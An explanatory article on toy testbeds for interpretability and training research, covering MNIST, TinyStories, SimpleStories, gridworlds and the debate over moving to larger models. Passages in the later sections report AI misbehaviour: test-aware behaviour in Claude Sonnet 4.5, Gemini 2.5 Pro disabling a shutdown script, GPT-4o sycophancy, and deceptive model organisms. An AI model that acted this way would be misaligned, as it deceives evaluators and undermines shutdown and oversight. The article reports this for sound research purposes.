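# Small-model testbeds for interpretability and training methods: MNIST autoencoders, TinyStories language models and gridworld agents

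## MNIST autoencoders, TinyStories models and gridworld agents: what they are

A toy testbed is a small model with a simplified task, which researchers use to try out ideas with little compute. Research on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network) and on new training methods often starts with one. Three common kinds are an autoencoder that compresses pictures of handwritten digits, a language model trained on stories for small children, and an agent that moves around a small grid. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used all three to test a training method that masks gradients to control which parts of a network each piece of data updates.

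### How a network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from random values and adjusts them until the output is good. The loss is a number that measures how far the output is from what the trainer wanted, so lower is better. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter moved a little. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with fresh examples.

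For example, suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the output is 2. With squared error, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16, and its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The slope is negative, so raising *w* lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from *w* raises it to 1.8, which changes the output to 3.6 and the loss to 5.76. Ten more such steps bring *w* to within 0.01 of 3, the value that gives the right answer.

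Neural networks compute in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. A network made only of such layers is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes text that has been split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, its embedding. In every layer, attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, and an MLP processes each position by itself. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and one of 0.1 gives 2.30.

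In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and collects reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent isn't told which actions are correct. The gridworld below is a worked example.

### MNIST and the autoencoder

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a number from 0 (white background) to 255 (black). The digits came from NIST, the US standards agency, which had collected one batch from Census Bureau employees and another from high-school students. The employees' batch was much cleaner. LeCun, Cortes and Burges mixed the two half and half and made sure that no writer appears in both the training and test sets (*The MNIST Database*).

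MNIST leaves little room for improvement as a test of digit recognition. LeCun and colleagues list error rates from 12% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks in 2012. Researchers still use the dataset because it is convenient for trying other things.

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short vector (the encoding) and rebuilds the input from it. In Cloud and colleagues' version, an encoder turns the 784 pixel values of an MNIST image into 32 numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into 784 pixel values. The encoder and decoder are both small MLPs. Because 32 numbers can't hold 784 arbitrary values, the network can't just copy its input and has to learn regularities in how people write digits.

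The score is the average difference between each pixel in the rebuilt image and the same pixel in the original, so it requires no human judgement. If four pixels were 0, 255, 255 and 0 and came back as 10, 235, 250 and 5, the average error is 10. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't need digit labels either, but the experimenter can use them to look for where in the 32 numbers the network stores information about, say, sevens.

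A single layer that maps 784 pixels directly to 32 numbers has 784 × 32 = 25,088 weights, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters.

### TinyStories

Language models of around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely produce more than a few words of consistent English, according to *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023). Eldan and Li suspected that the training data was the cause. A model trained on Wikipedia has to store a huge number of facts along with the grammar, and a small model may not have the capacity for both. So they built a corpus that kept the grammar and everyday reasoning but covered a much narrower range of content.

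GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories. Repeatedly asking such a model for a toddler's story produces much the same story, even with the randomness turned up. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four might know. For each story, they randomly drew a verb, a noun and an adjective from this list, along with features such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. One prompt called for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with a dialogue and a bad ending, and GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl named Lily whose roof falls in on her decorations during a storm. The stories can include words outside the list, and the models trained on them used the 10,000 most common tokens. *Self-Ablating Transformers*, a later paper that used the corpus for training, gives its size as 2 million stories.

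Most of the models that Eldan and Li trained have between 1 million and 35 million parameters, and each of these trains on a single graphics card in 30 hours or less. The largest model has roughly 80 million parameters.

Stories are harder to grade than digits, so Eldan and Li used GPT-4 as the grader. They wrote about 50 story openings by hand, many of which broke off mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. GPT-4 treated the completions as a student's work, wrote a short assessment, and scored grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening out of ten. When a 28-million-parameter model completed the thunderstorm story, GPT-4 gave it 8 for grammar, 7 for creativity and 7 for consistency. It criticized the completion for dropping the shiny decorations from the plot and estimated the student's age as between ten and twelve.

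| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, about 1M parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories, about 2.5M | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories, about 8.3M | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories, about 28M | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2 large, 774M | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The four TinyStories models in the table all have eight layers and differ in width. Writing grammatically takes fewer parameters than keeping a story consistent, and even the largest model is well short of GPT-4 in creativity.

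Individual completions give a better sense of what these models can do. In one prompt, Lily asks her mother for a dog, the mother says no, and the text stops at "so instead she asked...". The 2.5-million-parameter model continues with Lily asking her mother for a dog again, while the 28-million-parameter model has her ask her father for a cat. In another prompt, a mother is asked whether cows can fly. She answers yes in the completions from the models with 1, 2.5 and 8.3 million parameters. The 28-million-parameter model has her answer no, though it also completes a prompt by saying that people in France speak English. Depth matters separately from size. A model with 21 million parameters but only one layer wrote passable sentences and got some facts right, but it failed every prompt that required tracking who had what.

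So a model with fewer than 10 million parameters can write fluent English, if the English is simple enough. The margin over GPT-2 deserves some caution, because the test consisted of children's stories and only the TinyStories models had trained on nothing else. The grader was also GPT-4, which, along with GPT-3.5, had written their training data. Word-for-word copying does not explain the result, because most four- and five-word sequences in the generated stories never occur in the training data. But Eldan and Li acknowledge that they could not rule out a model reusing a plot and changing the details.

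The simplicity of TinyStories both helps and limits researchers who want to look inside a network. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) describes the corpus as useful for quick prototyping and predicts that models trained on it will contain simple mechanisms, such as one for identifying who receives an object in a sentence, but no very intricate ones.

### SimpleStories

TinyStories is repetitive despite the random words in its prompts. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found that 59% of the stories contain "once upon a time" and 17% contain "a little girl named". They also found duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic violence. The stories aren't labeled by subject, so a researcher who wants only stories about pirates has to search for the word "pirate".

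Models learn the repetition in their training data. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on TinyStories and listed the strongest links in its weights from one token to the next. The strongest link was from the start of a text to "once". Garbled characters made up roughly 6 to 10% of the strongest links. Findings about that model would therefore partly reflect quirks of one dataset.

SimpleStories, a replacement for TinyStories, has 2 million stories in English and another 2 million in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt sets a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device, for example responsibility, secret societies, lyric writing and inner monologue. It also asks for an opening word of a given type with a given first letter, so that fewer stories begin with "once upon a time". The most common four-word phrase is "took a deep breath", which appears in 7% of the stories.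 Each story is labelled with the settings from its prompt.

The new models have between 1.25 million and 35 million parameters, and a GPT-based judge rated them above the older TinyStories-33M. Part of the improvement comes from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. With the same architecture and stories, replacing GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with a purpose-built one of 4,096 raised the coherence score by 26.7 points out of 100. Finke and colleagues did not train a purpose-built tokenizer for TinyStories, so it is hard to say how much the better stories contributed.

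The same work reports that TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters including embeddings. The embeddings account for 38.6 million of these, with 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. Two models labeled as having 33 million parameters can therefore differ in size by a factor of two, depending on whether the count includes embeddings.

### Gridworlds

A gridworld is a simulated board of squares on which an agent moves and collects reward. The state is the full situation at one moment, including the positions of the agent and other objects. The actions are the moves available to the agent. The reward is a number the agent receives after each move. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and is usually a neural network that takes a state and outputs a probability for each move.

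Cloud and colleagues built a gridworld of 5 by 5 squares. One square, chosen at random, holds a diamond and another holds a ghost. The agent can move north, south, east or west, and the episode ends when it reaches either object or has made 32 moves. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the diamond, −1 for reaching the ghost, and 0 otherwise.

An agent should also hurry, and discounting takes care of that. The discounted return of a path adds up its rewards but shrinks each later one by a factor γ for every move that came before it:

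G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Cloud and colleagues set γ to 0.97. Suppose the agent starts in the south-west corner and the diamond lies two squares east and one north. If the agent moves east, east, north, its rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the return is 0 + 0.97 × 0 + 0.97² × 1 = 0.941. If it takes seven moves to reach the same diamond, the return is 0.97⁶ = 0.833. If the ghost is two squares north of the start and the agent walks straight into it, the return is 0.97 × (−1) = −0.97.

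Training runs many episodes and, after each batch, adjusts the policy's parameters so that moves followed by a high return become more likely. Cloud and colleagues ran 328 million moves for each policy, which is practical only because simulating a move takes very little compute. The board is also small enough that there are only 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ways to place an agent, a diamond and a ghost on separate squares, and a person can see what the agent should do in any of them.

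### Three senses of "toy"

People may call an experiment a toy because its model has few parameters, its data are simple, or its task is artificial, meaning that nobody needs it done for its own sake. The gridworld agent is a toy in all three senses, but the other two testbeds are toys in only some of them. A TinyStories model is small and trained on simple text, but its task, predicting the next token, is the same one used to train large language models. The MNIST digits are simple, but they come from real people's handwriting.

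Models can also get larger while the task stays artificial. Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million parameters on educational web pages and forced it to keep what it learned about the word "California" in one chosen slot of its internal state. The model is ten times the size of a typical TinyStories model and learns from real text, but no user needs it to store knowledge this way. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) went to 800 million parameters and a mixture of web text, code and scientific papers. One ability it aimed to make possible to switch off was programming in Lisp, a fairly rare language that stood in for a company's private code. GPT-4, which is larger still, was also tested on the simple TinyStories task.

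The distinction matters because a bigger model would resolve a worry about size, but even one a thousand times bigger wouldn't resolve the worry that nobody would ever need "California" in a single slot. Comparisons are also harder to interpret when several things change at once. Roland and colleagues also ran their method on a 26-million-parameter SimpleStories model, but that experiment differed from the 800-million-parameter one in model size, data and the abilities to be removed.

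### Model organisms, ground truth, baselines and transfer

In AI safety, a "model organism" usually means a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait, such as lying when a certain phrase appears, so that they can study the trait or check whether a detection method finds it. The term comes from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers breed for study. A model organism may be as large as any commercial model, so it need not be a toy testbed. An MNIST autoencoder is a toy testbed but not a model organism in this sense, because it has no bad trait. A gridworld agent deliberately trained to chase ghosts whenever nobody was checking would be both. Usage varies, and Finke and colleagues apply the term to small story models in general.

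Ground truth is the correct answer, known because the experimenter built the data, the task or the network. On the 5-by-5 board it is exact. Experimenters can hide from the training process whether the agent reached a diamond or a ghost, and still score the finished policy on which one it reached. Ground truth is less certain for generated stories. A SimpleStories label records what the prompt asked for, but the story GPT-4o-mini wrote may not match it. When Finke and colleagues had the same model read finished stories and pick the labels from the full list, it recovered the topic 49% of the time and the style 14.5%. Both figures beat guessing, and a better reader might do better, but a method that sorts stories by style would be relying on doubtful labels.

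A baseline is a simpler or standard method that researchers compare a new one against, and the choice of baseline affects how good a result looks. A new digit classifier with a 2% error rate looks strong compared with a linear classifier at 12%, but weak compared with a method at 0.23%.

A result transfers if it holds in a larger or more realistic setting than the one where it was found, and it can transfer fully or only in part. Suppose a method deletes everything a story model has learned about forests and leaves the rest of its writing intact. On a model trained on web text, the same method might delete a topic just as cleanly, delete it but damage related knowledge, or delete it but perform worse than a baseline it had beaten on the story model. A researcher could report any of these outcomes as "the method works at scale", so a claim of transfer has to specify which part of the small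 result held up.

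## The case for testing on small models first

Many researchers try a new method on a small model and pay for a large run only if the small one goes well. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, calls this use of small experiments "ubiquitous" in language-model development. The most obvious reason is that small runs cost less. They are also easier to control, because researchers can repeat them, change one thing at a time and, if they built the task themselves, check the result against a known right answer.

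### Cost and repeated runs

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. Researchers usually increase both together, so a model with ten times the parameters takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that, by this rule, one run of a 1-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Their 4-million-parameter models train in under an hour on a single graphics card. Allen-Zhu (2025) estimates in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* that one run of an 8-billion-parameter model costs roughly $100,000.

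At that price, researchers rarely repeat a run to check whether the result was luck. Allen-Zhu used the budget to try different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and did not repeat runs with new random starting values. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models several times on the same data and found that benchmark accuracy could vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With that much noise, the difference between one run with a new method and one without it has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 1-point gain is weak evidence that the method helps. With 50 runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.4 points, and a 1-point gain is probably real.

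Small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, so tuning them uses up some of the compute they save. When Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random, 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They found no regular relationship between size and loss when they tried 4 settings at each size, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. A researcher could therefore easily reject a good method after testing it on a tiny model with a single untuned setting. Still, 256 runs at 4 million parameters use less than half a percent of the compute of one run at 1 billion.

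Lourie and colleagues tried this approach on the question of whether transformers should rescale the numbers before or after each attention or MLP step. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Hundreds of small runs, which together used about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters, pointed to the same answer. But Lourie and colleagues already knew the answer, and one of their two ways of extrapolating predicted that the other design would eventually do better. They also limit their claim to changes in the model, because small runs are a less reliable guide when the training data changes.

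### One difficulty at a time

In 2020, when much of the field was building ever larger models, *Scaling down Deep Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) argued for the control that small ones offer. It compares MNIST to the fruit fly. Scientists worked out the basics of genetics on peas, flies and mice long before anyone sequenced the human genome, partly because a fly's life cycle lasts only days. Similarly, a good MNIST classifier trains in under a minute. Greydanus lists several standard techniques that began as MNIST experiments, including dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and Adam (a widely used rule for adjusting parameters). The list includes only successes, so without a count of the ideas that worked on MNIST and nowhere else, we can't tell from it how encouraging a good MNIST result should be.

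Greydanus built MNIST-1D, a smaller and harder dataset than MNIST, because nearly every classifier does well on MNIST. Each example starts as one of ten simple curves that resemble the digits. A short program shifts and stretches the curve, adds noise and reduces it to 40 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. The training set has 4,000 examples.

| Test accuracy (Greydanus) | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
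|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| MLP | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, so it can recognize a shape wherever it appears. The shuffled version scrambles the 40 numbers in the same way for every example, so neighboring numbers no longer belong together. The MLP does equally well on both versions, while the convolutional network loses 38 points on the shuffled one. The comparison isolates one property of the network and measures its contribution, and anyone can rerun it in a few minutes.

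Another of Greydanus's experiments shows that a small test can mislead. Greydanus used a second network to learn the nonlinear function inside a classifier. The learned function clearly beat the standard ones on MNIST-1D, but its final results were only middling in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Greydanus suspected that repeating the learning procedure on larger models would help, and presented small experiments as a complement to large ones.

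Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. It argues that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on ordinary text is a poor way to compare designs, because chance can move the model's benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. It proposes training small models on artificial tasks that each require one skill, and compares this approach to the use of frictionless planes in physics. In one task, the model reads a scrambled list of links from each item to the next and must immediately name the item that lies, say, eight links after a given one. The experimenter knows the right answer and can set the difficulty by changing the number of links.

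These tasks led Allen-Zhu to add "Canon layers", which mix the numbers for each token with those for the three tokens before it. In the small tests, the layers roughly doubled the number of links a model could follow. Allen-Zhu then trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on web text. Transformers with Canon layers beat those without at every size, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on an average of 13 benchmarks. This is good evidence for testing small first, because an idea found with models of under 100 million parameters also worked in models about 80 times as large.

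However, the large runs couldn't show whether Canon layers help with long chains, as they seemed to on the small tasks, because even at 8 billion parameters no model reliably beat guessing on questions that required just two links. Allen-Zhu sees this as an argument for the small tasks, which can rank designs on skills that affordable large runs can't measure. That may be right, but until someone can check those rankings at scale, they aren't evidence that the small-task results carry over to large models.

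### Small models as a place to learn

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had trained and released 12 toy language models with one to four layers, made a different case in late 2022. Like the TinyStories models, these toy models are trained on the same task as large models. Their input text and predictions are easy to read, and one or two layers leave little room for complicated computation in between.

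Nanda acknowledges that the real goal is to understand large models, but gives two reasons to study small ones. The first is that large models may contain the same mechanisms. The main example is the induction head, a part of the attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Nanda and colleagues found it in two-layer models and then in every larger model they examined. The second reason is that researchers can learn from small models how to take a network apart. Nanda was less sure of this, since some techniques that worked well on toy models worked less well on bigger ones, but guessed that enough lessons would carry over to justify a good deal of work, as long as researchers checked whether they did. The team Nanda leads has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in current models, as Nanda explains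 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a stricter standard for explaining a network. ARC wants explanations complete enough to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights instead of measuring it on examples. For a 10-parameter network that picks the smaller of two numbers, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC has not yet managed to explain a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

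Large language models can easily do the same task, so ARC concludes that anyone who hopes to explain them fully will probably first have to be able to explain networks of a few hundred parameters easily. This argument assumes only that methods that fail on small networks will also fail on large ones, which is easier to believe than that successes will transfer. A method that can't fully explain 432 parameters is unlikely to fully explain billions. But the argument matters only to people who want a full explanation. A method could fail ARC's test and still give useful partial answers about a large model.

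### Discarding what does not scale

A reader defended toy problems in a reply to *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, in which Stephen Casper looked back on two interpretability puzzles he had set and wrote that future ones should not be toys. The reader argued that toy problems are open to more people and cheaper to iterate on, and that they let a researcher work on one part of a problem without solving the others. They also suit immature methods, which rarely perform well enough at first to justify a large budget. The reader added that researchers "can always discard" the toy solutions that don't scale.

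A student can do research on small models without asking anyone for money. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small trained networks for anyone to reverse-engineer, each with a starter notebook, including one that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. In *Scaling Down Deep Learning with MNIST-1D*, Greydanus and Kobak (2024) report that all their experiments run within minutes, often without a graphics card.

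Discarding ideas that fail at scale corrects only one kind of mistake. If an idea works on a small model but fails on a large one, the large run exposes the failure, and only that run is wasted. But an idea that fails on the small model never gets a large run, so nobody finds out if it would have worked at scale.

### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much these mistakes can matter. A lab has 100 ideas but doesn't know which 10 would work at scale. A small test costs $50 and a large one $10,000. The small test passes 80% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones.

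| | Pass the small test | Fail the small test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Bad ideas | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Of the 35 ideas that pass, 8 are good, so passing raises the chance that an idea is good from 10% to about 23%. Failing lowers it to about 3% (2 in 65). Testing all 100 ideas at large scale would cost $1 million. Screening them first would cost $5,000 for the small tests and $350,000 for large tests of the 35 that pass, or $355,000 in total. The lab would save $645,000 but lose 2 good ideas, so screening is worthwhile unless a good idea is worth more than about $322,500 to the lab.

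The price of the small test hardly matters. If careful tuning made it 20 times as expensive, the total would still be only $450,000. The pass rates matter much more, and Bayes' rule shows how:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of good ideas ÷ pass rate of bad ideas)

Here the odds before are 10 to 90, and 0.8 ÷ 0.3 is about 2.7, which gives odds of 8 to 27.

Now suppose that the small test passes good and bad ideas equally often, at 35% each. The ratio is 1, so passing leaves the chance that an idea is good at 10%. The lab still runs 35 large tests and spends $355,000, but on average it finds only 3.5 good ideas. Choosing 35 ideas at random would have worked just as well and saved the $5,000 spent on small tests. The small test can even be worse than random choice if the good ideas help only large models. If it passes 20% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad, an idea that passes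 has about a 7% chance of being good and one that fails has about an 11% chance, so the lab would do better to pursue the ideas that fail.

### How often small tests are right

The dispute over small models is largely about these two pass rates. Screening makes sense if good ideas usually show some promise on a toy model and bad ones usually don't, but not if toy results are almost useless for predicting results on large models. Researchers know the costs fairly well but rarely measure the pass rates.

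A lab that runs large tests only on ideas that passed small ones can count how many of those fail at scale, but it can't tell how many of the ideas it dropped would have worked. Running more small experiments doesn't answer that question. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that experiments on small models can reliably estimate real causal effects in those models, but only larger runs can show whether the effects hold at scale.

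*DataDecide* measured how often experiments on small models correctly predict which of two datasets is better for training a larger one. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets, so they could also see how the largest models performed on the datasets that the small experiments would have rejected. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset for a 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The project took about 820,000 hours on high-end graphics cards, which helps explain why such measurements are rare.

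The result also depended on the score used for the small models. On two programming benchmarks, small models were almost no help in choosing a dataset when the score was the share of problems solved, because they solved hardly any. When the score was instead the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, the choice was right about 80% of the time. On two math benchmarks, neither score helped. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also reports that the losses of small and large models can be highly correlated even on tasks where the small model does no better than chance. A small model that can't do a task may therefore still be useful for testing ideas about it.

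Both studies are about training data, and 1 billion parameters is small by current standards. An 80% success rate at choosing between datasets doesn't measure how often a good interpretability tool or a bad training method would pass on a toy testbed. To estimate that, researchers would have to test methods on large models whether they had passed or failed on small ones.

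## The case for moving to larger models

Some researchers think their field spends too long on small models. One proposal is to work directly on realistic systems, meaning capable models trained on ordinary data and doing things people care about. A more cautious proposal is to start small and move to larger models in stages, with a test at each stage that could end the project.

### Casper's critique

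Stephen Casper set out much of the case in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, a 2023 series of posts that judged interpretability tools by whether engineers could use them to find and fix faults in AI systems. Replying to the reader who defended toy problems, Casper argued that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by working out the calculations inside it, had been "relatively unproductive" partly because of toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and poor scalability.

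Casper thought toy problems were too easy to explain. A person could solve many of them with a short program, so researchers can guess the program first and then look for it in the network. But people train neural networks mainly for tasks where nobody knows how to write the program. Casper expected the serious failures of advanced systems to come from mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

Hand-picking tasks makes the results look better than they are. A researcher who tries ten tasks and publishes the one with a neat explanation has learned little about how often neat explanations exist. Casper called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He set two puzzles partly so that the solvers couldn't choose the task. Scalability was also a problem because experts were thinking up each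 explanation by hand, which nobody could do for a model with billions of parameters.

A larger model would not fix all of this, because a researcher can hand-pick an easy behavior there too, and explaining it by hand takes even longer. Casper wanted the field to put less of its effort into toy work, not to stop it entirely.

### Google DeepMind's pivot

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda's team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed by progress toward that goal, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Newer models had also begun to do things worth studying, such as noticing when someone is testing them.

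The team now starts from a goal it calls a North Star, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can study future models yet, so the team picks a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that should track progress toward the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, and develops new ones only if those fail.

Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehavior on the company's existing alignment tests because it was good at recognizing tests and behaved well on them. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, misbehavior rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the subtraction could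 itself have pushed the model toward misbehavior, though it doubts this. Nanda said in a talk that researchers could not have studied this behavior a year earlier. This is a strong reason to use capable models for some questions, since a model that writes children's stories can't recognize a test.

For open-ended exploration, Google DeepMind recommends "robustly useful" settings, such as real cases of deception by deployed models. It leaves out toy models, constructed model organisms and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, because they are so artificial and so far from frontier models (the most capable ones at the time) that a researcher can easily end up "studying weird quirks that will not generalise". But it adds that "there can be great projects here", provided that they meet a higher standard and have a convincing goal and proxy task. One of its own suggested proxy tasks uses a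 model organism. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to discover it.

The team's main regret is more about how it measured progress than about model size. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which learn to split a model's internal activations into many features, few of them active at once. It scored them on how accurately they could rebuild the activations from few features. The scores improved, but the team didn't learn whether the technique was useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The features did help researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a person or place. Researchers had already applied sparse autoencoders to frontier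 models by then, so the problem wasn't a lack of larger models.

### Problems that matter

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urged the field to study "problems that really matter" instead of choosing only toy problems that show off a method and hoping someone else will find a use for it. One of Potts's examples is OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look at the model's internals.

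Potts defended interpretability against its skeptics and wanted theory and free exploration to continue alongside more practical work. Potts and Google DeepMind both favor studying problems that matter, but Potts advised the field to diversify away from AI safety, whereas Google DeepMind chooses its problems for their importance to safety.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) turns similar advice into a checklist. Researchers should apply their methods to large models and real data, beat standard baselines such as prompting and further training, and show that the method doesn't damage the model's other abilities. Orgad and colleagues value simplified settings as controlled testbeds but warn that the insights may not transfer. For example, many researchers study only how a model predicts a single next token, while users ask for whole answers.

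### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for working directly on realistic systems has roughly four premises:

1. Small models differ in kind from large ones, so findings about them may not apply.
2. Researchers tune methods to the testbed they use, so a method developed on a toy may work only there.
3. Attention is limited, and time spent on toys is time not spent on systems that matter.
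4. Capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now cheap to study.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an early attempt to find features in small MNIST classifiers, with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The team expected this to be easier than working on language models, but it was harder. The features looked like templates for whole digits, with several for different ways of drawing the same digit. To reconstruct the activations accurately, the team needed either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once. It couldn't tell whether it had found the network's own features or just clusters of similar images.

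The team switched to language models and had more success. One of its guesses about why MNIST had gone less well was that small models are "pathological in some way" and lack clear concepts. Another was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. If small models do lack clear concepts, they are a poor place to develop tools for finding concepts.

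However, the language models suggest more continuity. Anthropic found that features in the last layer of an eight-layer transformer looked much like those in a one-layer transformer. Earlier layers had more abstract features, including one for text with strong negative emotions. In models with billions of parameters, many features responded to the same concept in several languages. So at least some of what the team learned from the one-layer model carried over, but the larger models also had features that the small one lacked. The team chose its eight-layer examples while looking for features relevant to safety, so the examples don't show how common such features are.

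Results from large models don't always generalize either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) lists findings that fail to generalize as a recurring problem in research on large language models. A researcher who starts with a large model doesn't have to show that a result from a small model carries over to a larger one, but still has to check whether the result holds for other models.

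Tuning a method to its testbed is a worse problem when each run takes little compute, because researchers can try more variants. Suppose someone tries 20 variants, none of which makes any difference, and luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Rerunning that variant with new random starting values would expose this kind of luck.

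Repeated runs would not show that a method exploits a quirk of the testbed, such as the "once upon a time" openings in TinyStories, because the quirk is present in every run. The researcher needs a different testbed, but a second small dataset would often be enough.

Research attention is limited, and the harder question is where one more researcher would do the most good. A Google DeepMind team suspects that too many people do curiosity-driven basic science because they enjoy it. But the team admits that it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, and that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights. Its members disagree about how much basic science the field needs. Potts has watched neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to central, and is reluctant to dismiss whole areas of research.

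Working with large models also takes up researchers' attention. Experiments run more slowly, and Google DeepMind notes that every complication in a method causes more difficulty on a frontier model.

Capable models can be cheap to study, depending on what the researcher wants to do. Google DeepMind didn't need to look at any activations when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown instruction did, the model always complied.

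Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues point out, so outside researchers can't use them on many of the most powerful models. Size is also an obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes and fit on one good graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters needs 2,000 gigabytes, or 25 cards with 80 gigabytes each. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), the necessary experiments on very large open models cost too much for most academic labs, and the most detailed analyses are still of models with only a few layers.

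Open weights help even less with testing a new way to train a model from scratch, because researchers have to pay for the training themselves. The premise therefore holds for researchers who want to prompt a large model or examine the activations of a medium-sized one, but not for those who want to map a huge model in detail or test a new pretraining method.

### Drifting proxies and unexplained successes

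A proxy task on a large model can also fail to measure what researchers care about. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy could differ from their real target, and to test on different data. The same advice applies to toy testbeds because they, like proxy tasks, are substitutes for systems that researchers can't yet study.

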